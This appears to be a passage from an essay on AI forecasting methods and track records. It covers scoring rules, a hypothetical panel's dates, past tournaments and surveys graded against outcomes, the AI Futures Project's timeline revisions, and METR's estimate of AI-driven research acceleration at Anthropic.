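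- **Private information.** A forecaster may ignore a fact that she thinks the other group doesn't know. Large groups help. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%.
- **Laziness.** Everyone may settle for the obvious answer. Organisers can require written reasons and give prizes for the best ones.
- **Collusion.** Friends in different groups can agree on an answer, so organisers need to keep membership secret.

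Expected bias and private information are particularly serious problems for dissenters. If Ana expects the other group's median to be 2036, reciprocal scoring gives her a reason to answer 2036 even though she believes the date will be 2028. An employee who has seen an unreleased model has a similar reason to leave out what she knows. A panel that used only reciprocal scoring could suppress the early warnings it most needs, and would reward members for all making the same mistake. It should also collect the dates its members actually believe, and keep the two sets separate.

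### Letting the panel vote later

A panel can also make an event scoreable by promising to settle it with a majority vote, as LEAP does for AGI. When other questions with no reliable data reach their resolution date, the institute plans to ask panellists for their best estimate of the true value.

A vote gives a clear result, but it measures the panel's opinion. Someone who thinks AGI will exist in 2045 and that most colleagues will take five years to accept it should answer 2050. The result also depends on who is on the panel by then, and members who stay on will be judging their own forecasts.

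In LEAP's first report, the institute published 23% as the chance of rapid AI progress. The figure came from experts' predictions of how the panel would vote in 2030, so the institute had confused an event with a vote about it.

The forum writer titotal, in *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, pointed out that the report had confused three questions:

- How likely is rapid progress?
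- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer?
- What share of the panel will answer "rapid"?

LEAP had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid". A footnote wrongly described this as the likelihood that the panel would choose "rapid", and the main text reported the answers as the chance of rapid progress itself.

The difference can be large. Imagine a forecaster who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to answer "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to do so if it isn't. The average share she expects is

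0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

LEAP scores single-number answers by squared error, so her best answer is her mean, 36%. If it used absolute error, her best answer would be her median, 20%. Neither number is her probability of rapid progress. If another forecaster with the same view of the panel answered 23%, that forecaster's probability of rapid progress would be only about 4%.

The experts may have held quite different views of the panel, so no correction can convert the published 23% into a probability. Some respondents also misread the question, which ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios. One superforecaster later said he had misunderstood it.

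After titotal and another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, raised the problem, the institute reworded the result to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote both the LEAP report and the reciprocal scoring study, defended the question. The institute wanted something it could score, and he argued that people's predictions of the panel can be more useful than their own views. For example, if a stubborn panellist would answer "rapid" whatever happened, asking him what his colleagues will say is more informative. Karger also thought the error was too small to affect the report's main findings.

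That defence explains why the institute asked about the panel, but not why it didn't also ask people for their own views. Titotal suggested asking for the chance of each scenario directly, then asking how the panel is likely to vote and how many members would agree if a given scenario came true. The institute could score in 2030 the answers about the panel, and still publish what experts believe about AI.

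Ana, Ben and Chen's panel could do the same by asking when AI will cross the threshold and, separately, when most members will agree that it has. If Chen answers 2040 and 2043, readers can see that she expects most members to take three years to agree that AI has crossed the threshold.

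## How forecasts of AI capabilities have turned out

Few forecasts of dangerous thresholds can be checked yet. But panels have been predicting AI's test scores, revenue and mathematical results for years, and many of those predictions can now be compared with what happened. In most cases, AI reached the predicted levels sooner than the forecasters expected.

### The tournament of 2022

The largest early record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who answered 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and other subjects. By September 2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes, and the institute published an accuracy report.

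Four of these questions were about AI's performance on tests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
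| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The experts did worse on green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts did so by more. Experts in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, so the AI experts' better record may come partly from enthusiasm for their own field.

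The machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran earlier contests to forecast AI performance on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, the first in 2021 with professional superforecasters. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), progress exceeded the forecasts both times, and experts underestimated it even more than the forecasters did.

Individual participants in the 2022 tournament also failed to beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that even the median beat the trend line. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, both of which suit simple methods. Still, a panel that publishes a date should probably include the trend line's date next to it.

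The median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range views to trust, but the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of long-range risk were all close to zero.

Participants who were good at predicting *other people's* forecasts, however, tended to give lower estimates of risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Reciprocal scoring, which uses that skill as a stand-in for accuracy, would therefore have favoured the less worried forecasters. Outcomes so far don't show that either the more worried or the less worried forecasters were more accurate.

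### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 members of the public about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The respondents were not representative of wider opinion. According to Epoch AI, which helped to analyse the results, half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Most of those with experience in AI had five years or less.

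| Question for the end of 2025 | Level given to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
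| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts look impressive, but the FrontierMath result slightly overstates the respondents' foresight. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 24%. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that this score was already above the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts, which must have raised the final median towards 40%.

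The large forecasting error on Cybench has a similar cause. The organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. This explains some of the 20-point error, but probably not all of it. Some respondents also expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

The revenue forecast was the least accurate, and here too an outdated starting figure contributed to the error. The $4.7 billion given to respondents included an OpenAI number from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the correct total for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow to 3.4 times the figure given. Applied to the correct figure, the same growth would have produced about $22 billion, still well short of the actual $30.4 billion. Respondents therefore underestimated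 revenue growth over the year, even though they expected AI to transform the world within a few years.

### Four forecasts of declared thresholds

The same survey is one of the few records of people forecasting declared thresholds. OpenAI's framework at the time rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four risk categories. For each category, AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would report, by 31 December 2025, a model that reached a stated level before the company applied any safeguards.

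| Category | Level when asked | Level to reach | Median probability | Epoch AI's grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium or higher | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy (including self-improvement and avoiding shutdown) | Low | Medium or higher | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Medium | High or higher | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium | High or higher | 40% | Void |

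Two of these resolved within months, when OpenAI's Deep Research reached Medium in cybersecurity and o3-mini reached Medium in autonomy. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the framework. It dropped persuasion and put biological and chemical risks in a new category with a new definition. Binksmith and colleagues concluded in May that they would have to void the CBRN question as well. Epoch AI later graded it as a yes because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old definition.

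If the CBRN question counts, the forecasters' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to every question. If it is void, their score is a respectable 0.14. A panel that forecasts a developer's declarations should therefore say in advance how it will score a question if the developer rewrites its definitions.

Forecasters' written reasons help explain the low figure for CBRN. Under the old framework, a model could reach High either by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningfully better help to someone with basic training. Many forecasters argued that the first would be hard, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they underestimated the second, which was enough on its own. When OpenAI released Deep Research, shortly after the survey closed, it warned that its models were close to giving novices meaningful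 help with known biological threats.

### LEAP's forecasts so far

Most of LEAP's questions resolve in 2027 or later, but AI has already reached some of the levels that the panel expected it to reach years from now. In October 2026, Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared forecasts by the panel, AI researchers and company leaders with what had happened. The table combines his figures with the Forecasting Research Institute's.

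| Question | Forecast | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score by 2030 | 75% (median expert) | 94% by September |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 (median expert) | OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one in September |
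| Share of work assisted by AI at the end of 2025 | About 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |

AI has improved on FrontierMath faster than even optimists forecast. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, only 23% of experts gave a median forecast of a score of 90% or more for 2030. Todd, who was more bullish than most, forecast 32% for the end of 2026, but AI passed that level in 2025.

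Forecasts of METR's time horizon were off by less, and part of the error came from the timing of the survey. Todd says the time horizon reached three hours in April, so a model with twice the record time horizon shown to panellists probably existed while they were answering. In October, he thought his own forecast of about six hours by the end of the year was on track. That would be well above all three groups' median forecasts.

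The Millennium Prize Problems are seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 as the most important unsolved problems in mathematics. Mathematicians had solved one by the time LEAP asked about them in August and September 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. According to Todd, the researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey in December 2024 had expected such an achievement around 2054. Todd himself had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

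LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) records why its panellists disagreed. Those with high forecasts often cited a statement by Google DeepMind's chief that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. They also argued that mathematics suits AI because a computer can check the answers. Those with low forecasts pointed out that people had solved only one of the problems in 25 years, or thought AI would need a new architecture to produce deep new ideas. That rate came from a period when only humans were working on the problems, so it was a poor guide once AI could work on them too.

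Some of the low forecasts, however, reflected the prize rules, which require at least two years between the publication of a solution and an award. Many panellists with low forecasts thought this made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible, whatever AI could do. If the question resolves only when the prize is awarded, it can't resolve before late 2028, so a forecaster who answered 5% for 2027 may be right despite having badly misjudged how soon AI could solve the problem. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is stricter still, because it requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its median forecast, from 17 forecasters, is December 2035.

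### Forecasts that ran too fast

Company leaders, by contrast, have mostly predicted progress too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent public predictions and had settled five by early September, four of them as misses. Three of the misses were leaders' forecasts for 2025: Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce. The fourth was an older prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The only hit was the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal.

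A success rate of one in five is less bad than it sounds, because the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions and its yes-or-no grades don't show how late an event was. Observer reports that in January 2026 the head of Anthropic's Claude Code said AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Amodei's own company therefore reached the forecast level within weeks of the deadline, and possibly before it. Todd's rule of thumb is that what leaders expected in six months took between six and eighteen months. Most of the leaders' dates for human-level AI, which range from 2026 to 2029, can't be scored yet.

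*AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred, though the gap was smaller than its reputation suggests. A self-assessment in February 2026 compared its predictions for 2025 with events and estimated, for each quantity, the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario. At a pace of 65%, for example, something predicted for twelve months after publication would take about eighteen and a half months.

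AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at roughly 65%, with large differences between measures:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the story had AI at 85% by the middle of 2025, and the best score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.
- Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months after the date in the story.
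- AI sped up AI research less than the story predicted, mainly because the authors had overestimated the speed-up at the start.

The total is an average across categories, which keeps the seven predictions about computing power, out of fifteen, from dominating. A simple average of all fifteen gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Todd, writing eight months later, puts the pace at 70% to 90% of the story's. At those speeds, an event due after twelve months takes between thirteen and seventeen months. Actual revenue is ahead of the story, which gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

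Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, although one of its authors had described it as a fast scenario. If progress is running at 80% of the pace of a forecaster's 20th-percentile scenario, that forecaster's median was probably too late, at least for this part of the scenario.

### The economy

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Todd expected the same and judges that they were right. This is the clearest success for people who expected slow change, and it fits the view of AI as a normal technology.

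The success of the GDP forecasts, though, depends on what counts as an effect of AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites the economist Jason Furman, who suggested that the AI boom accounted for roughly half of US growth in the first half of 2025. That growth came mostly from spending on data centres and equipment, which adds to GDP whether or not it makes anyone more productive. Forecasters who meant that AI wouldn't yet make workers much more productive therefore have a better claim to being right than those who meant that it wouldn't show up in the growth figures.

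Longer-range economic forecasts can't be checked yet. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of economists and other groups, who expected moderate AI progress to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual growth over the next five years. Even with rapid progress, only AI industry insiders expected growth above 4% a year. If AI progress continues at its recent speed, the rapid-progress forecast will be the relevant one.

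### One shared error about pace

Forecasters underestimated AI's scores in Steinhardt's contests, the 2022 tournament and LEAP, which involved different people in different years. The virology panel also underestimated them. Bad luck is a less plausible explanation for repeated misses than for a single one, since one burst of progress makes many related forecasts fail together.

Todd describes two mistakes that made his forecasts too slow. First, AI progress sped up in 2024 and the faster trend lasted, but in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, he misjudged how benchmark scores grow. On many benchmarks, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so someone who sees the first rise and keeps expecting two-point gains will be far too low once the score reaches 10%.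 Near the top of the scale, gains shrink because there is little room left to improve, which may be part of why forecasters overshot on SWE-bench Verified.

People can make the same error about pace even when they understand what drives progress. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra predicted AGI from the growth of computing power in a report known as Bio Anchors. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with foreseeing how AI would advance but considers her central date, in the 2050s, about twenty years too late. AGI by her definition hasn't arrived, so the twenty years is the gap between her date and newer forecasts, not a confirmed error.

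The record also exaggerates how much forecasters underestimated AI progress, because some forecasts are being judged before their target dates. LEAP's forecast of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 was already clearly too low in 2026, but if it had been too high, that couldn't have been shown until 2030. The same is true of the forecast about the Millennium problems. LEAP's experts also expected that by 2030 self-driving cars would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips and drugs discovered with AI would make up 5% of sales of recently approved drugs. If those forecasts are too optimistic, we won't know until then.

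Questions with a deadline that has passed avoid this bias. In the AI Digest survey, two of the five benchmark medians were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. In the tournament, all four AI forecasts were too low. Forecasters still tended to underestimate progress on these questions, but by less than the famous misses suggest, and the bullish group in the AI Digest survey was close to correct on most benchmarks.

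### Should faster forecasters get more weight?

Even if most people underestimated the pace of AI progress, those who expected faster progress were not necessarily more accurate. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the others, at least on FrontierMath, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance.

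One reason is that forecasters can expect high benchmark scores and still think human-level AI is far off. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* with Ege Erdil, a founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. They disagree mainly about how much benchmarks reveal, so another year of high scores gives neither of them much reason to change his mind.

How much Ana's panel should update after a surprise depends on the same distinction. Suppose AI reaches a high benchmark score two years early, and Ana had given this a 60% chance, Ben 30% and Chen 20%. The panel starts with equal weights, multiplies each member's weight by the probability they gave this outcome, and rescales the results to sum to 100%. Ana then has 55% of the weight, Ben 27% and Chen 18%. The linear pool's median moves from 2031 to late 2028, and its probability of crossing the threshold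 before 2030 rises from 42% to 61%.

But Chen thinks the threshold requires an invention, and she can believe that while expecting scores to rise quickly. If she, like Ana, had given the early score a 60% chance, they would each have 40% of the weight and Ben would have 20%. The median would still be 2031, and the chance of a crossing before 2030 would rise only to 45%. The panel can't choose between these two answers from the dates alone, so it needs to have asked everyone about the benchmark beforehand.

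The direction of an individual forecaster's errors can also change quickly. Ajeya Cotra, who in 2020 had expected much slower progress than occurred, came third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. She found that her 2025 forecasts had been too high on almost every benchmark and much too low on revenue. She then expected AI to score about 80% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% three months before then. She also thought AI probably still couldn't write a paper publishable in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal, which looks wrong after that autumn's proofs. A panel that lowered her 2026 benchmark forecasts because of her 2025 record would have made them less accurate.

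There is a good case for adjusting everyone's short-range forecasts of test scores towards the recent trend, but a much weaker one for giving more weight on distant dates to forecasters who expect fast progress. That would rely on their having been right once about the pace of progress, and in the 2022 tournament short-range accuracy was no guide to who would be right in the long run.

### Benchmarks are not dangers

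One could object that these results don't concern dangerous capabilities. A high score on FrontierMath doesn't show that a model can help someone make a pathogen. Epoch AI makes a similar point about RE-Bench, which tests AI on research problems with clear instructions and quick feedback. Real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many experiments running at once, so matching experts on the benchmark doesn't show that AI can automate that research.

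The objection is right about harm. Forecasters expected AI to help novices more than it did in Active Site's laboratory trial, so people do not always underestimate dangerous effects. Survey respondents also overestimated public concern about technology, which is another example of real-world effects lagging behind the technology.

The objection that high test scores don't show real-world usefulness is weaker for revenue, which beat forecasts by more than most benchmarks did. Companies don't pay tens of billions of dollars for high test scores alone. The objection is weaker still for thresholds such as OpenAI's, which are defined by tests and declarations and which trigger safeguards. The CBRN forecast, like many benchmark forecasts, was too low because people underestimated what models could already nearly do.

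Past errors give Ana, Ben and Chen a reason to check whether their dates are too late if they are forecasting when a developer will rate a model High in biology. The best evidence so far gives them no such reason if they are forecasting when a novice will actually succeed in making a pathogen, but that evidence comes from a small trial of models that are now old.

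## Revising a forecast

If past errors persuade Ana, Ben and Chen that their dates are too late, they should move the dates earlier now instead of waiting for the next surprise, because a forecast doesn't reflect what a forecaster believes if she already knows which way she will revise it.

As in the arithmetic of cruxes, her probability today should equal the average of those she expects to hold after the next piece of news. Suppose she gives a 40% chance that AI crosses a threshold before 2030. A test next month will take her to 70% if the model passes and to 20% if it fails. If r is her chance of a pass, then

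0.7r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.4

and r = 0.4. She has to think a fall more likely than a rise, because the rise would be larger. If she really thinks the model has an 80% chance of passing, the average is 60%, and she should say 60% today.

The rule also limits how much a forecast should move in total. Once the answer is known, the forecast ends at 0% or 100%. For a sound forecaster who starts at probability p, the squares of all the revisions along the way add up, on average, to p(1 − p). From 40%, that is 0.24. The test contributes an average of 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.06, which leaves 0.18 for all later revisions. If someone goes from 40% to 70% and back twice, the squares of her revisions add up to 0.36, yet she knows no more than when she started and is probably reacting to noise.

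### When every move goes the same way

The opposite mistake is updating too slowly. A forecaster at 20% who sees evidence that justifies 60% might move only ten points a quarter. She would then publish 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, and after the first two revisions a reader could guess the next. A long run of revisions in one direction therefore suggests that a forecaster is updating too slowly.

A run of revisions in the same direction doesn't prove that a forecaster is making a mistake. If rises and falls are equally likely, five revisions in a row will go the same way one time in 16, so about 19 members of a panel of 300 would have such a run by chance. Rises and falls often aren't equally likely, though. A forecaster might give a 50% chance that a threshold will be crossed within a year, spread evenly over the months. If nothing happens, her forecast should fall to 43% after three months, 33%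 after six, 20% after nine and zero at the end. Half the time she will revise downwards all year without making any mistake, because each small fall balances a small chance of a jump to 100%. A better test is whether one revision predicts the next across many questions.

The rule holds for the probability of a fixed event and for the mean date, but not for the median date. A panel can know in advance that its median will probably move to a later date.

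### Why a consensus date changes

A panel's date can change because its members have learned something, because the members are different people, or because time has passed.

If AI hasn't crossed the threshold by the start of 2029, Ana's forecast is refuted, because she was certain that it would have. Only Ben and Chen remain in the linear pool. Ben's probability reaches 100% at 2033 and Chen's doesn't begin to rise until 2035, so the pooled probability is 50% between those dates. The median therefore moves from 2031 to anywhere between 2033 and 2035, even though Ben and Chen haven't changed their forecasts. The pooled chance of a crossing before 2030 drops from 42% to 12.5%.

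The panel could have worked all this out in 2026 from the three curves. It gave a two-thirds chance that AI would not cross the threshold in 2027 or 2028, so it already expected its median to move later. The mean date follows the rule. It becomes 2035.5 if AI does not cross the threshold in those two years, and 2028 on average if it does. Weighting the two dates by their probabilities gives (2 × 2035.5 + 2028)/3 = 2033, the original mean.

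Individual forecasts also shift as time passes. If the event has not happened by the start of 2031, Ben's remaining probability covers 2031 to 2033 and his median becomes 2032. A forecaster who gives the event a constant 7% chance each year will always put the median about nine and a half years away, so a forecast can be consistent even if its median date keeps moving back.

A change in a group's membership can look the same from outside as members changing their minds. If Ana resigned in 2026, the median would immediately move to between 2033 and 2035. If somebody with Chen's views replaced her, it would move to 2037.5. The surveys by Grace and colleagues show a 13-year move between 2022 and 2023, but the 2023 survey had nearly four times as many respondents, so most of them can't have taken part in the 2022 survey.

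To isolate new evidence, a panel has to put the same question to the same people and ask for their reasons.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes its members' forecasts under their names. Its dates have moved in both directions.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
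| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to fire all its human software engineers to do so. The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone is harder to reach. It requires AI researchers good enough that the company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

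In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. The shift came mostly from a change of method, though readers could easily mistake it for a response to new developments in AI.

The spring revision did respond to new developments. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, listed the reasons: METR had improved its time-horizon measure, new models had continued the fast trend, and he now thought the time horizon was doubling every 4 months, not every 5.5. He had also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. It's useful that he listed this last change separately, because it is a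 judgement about where the threshold lies.

The August revision was small. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave each person's full range for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

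Their early dates nearly agree, but Lifland's 90% date is forty years after Kokotajlo's. A reader who saw only the medians would miss that.

### How the model produces a date

The AI Futures Model simulates how computing power and better algorithms raise AI ability, and how AI in turn speeds up AI research. One of its inputs is the level of ability that counts as an Automated Coder. Until August, the team set this level using only METR's time horizon, but nobody knows how long a time horizon an Automated Coder would have. So the team added two other ways of setting the level, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

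Uplift gets the most weight. A simple model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1 means no help. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives May 2028.

The forecast depends heavily on today's uplift, and the evidence about that is poor. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value, while staff at Anthropic had reported 4. With everything else unchanged, changing the uplift from 1.04 to 4 moves the forecast from spring 2030 to September 2027.

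The growth rate is also uncertain. Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which is a doubling about every two months, and the team lengthened that doubling time to allow for an unusually strong model. But AI Futures Project notes that the first figure was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the second was a geometric mean from a later survey. Some of the apparent growth may therefore come from the change in respondents and in the type of average.

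All three ways of setting the level gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. I put less weight on this than he does, because the same people chose the inputs to all three. The team acknowledges that it may have leaned unconsciously towards its existing views. Its members also adjust the model's results. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Lifland made his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes. He did the same in 2025, when the old model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone and he said 2030.

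### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

On 5 November 2026, METR published its findings from eleven weeks inside Anthropic. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

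The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but that METR considered these polls very weak evidence. METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, either of which would make the acceleration look too large.

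Five days later the AI Futures Project revised its dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is roughly 80% of the extra pace. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The team had just estimated that events were running at 70% to 90% of the pace of the *AI 2027* scenario, but it now put the AI speed-up five months ahead of that scenario.

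All the forecasters now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo's median had been around the end of 2028 and Lifland's around 2030. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. They reached these views after comparing several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
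|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model of a software feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
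| Keep only the model's runs that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method starts with thousands of runs, each a possible future, and discards those that don't match what METR found. Even among Kokotajlo's runs, under 4% matched, so the date comes from a small and unusual part of the original forecast. When the team also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later because the remaining runs grew less steeply.

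A surprise of this size should also make a forecaster doubt the model. Suppose she was 90% sure the model was right, and thinks a speed-up this large had a 4% chance if it was right and a 40% chance if it was wrong. The weights are now 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 for right and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for wrong, so the model is slightly more likely to be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. The simple extrapolations give some protection against an error in the model, but most of them use data from Anthropic and would share any error in that data.

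### Too large, too late or too thinly supported

Some critics thought the team should have revised its forecast sooner. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised that so many people were surprised. Six weeks before, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its safety document for Opus 5.5. Zvi made only minor changes to his views because he had already made the large ones. In terms of the expected-revision rule, he is accusing others of updating too slowly. The three successive revisions in 2026, all towards earlier dates, fit that accusation, but three is rather few to settle it, and they followed a revision towards later dates.

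Zvi considered the update overdue but thought it had left some people a little too confident. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and objected to treating superintelligence that year as the baseline.

A more basic objection is that the measurements don't reflect ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. This is good evidence that benchmark time horizons don't describe office work. It tells us less about Anthropic, which Naam notes has not released comparable data.

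The evidence about Anthropic is also hard to check because the company removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is alarmed, also wanted far more and better concrete evidence. METR's team had some internal disagreements, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it hard to say by how much.

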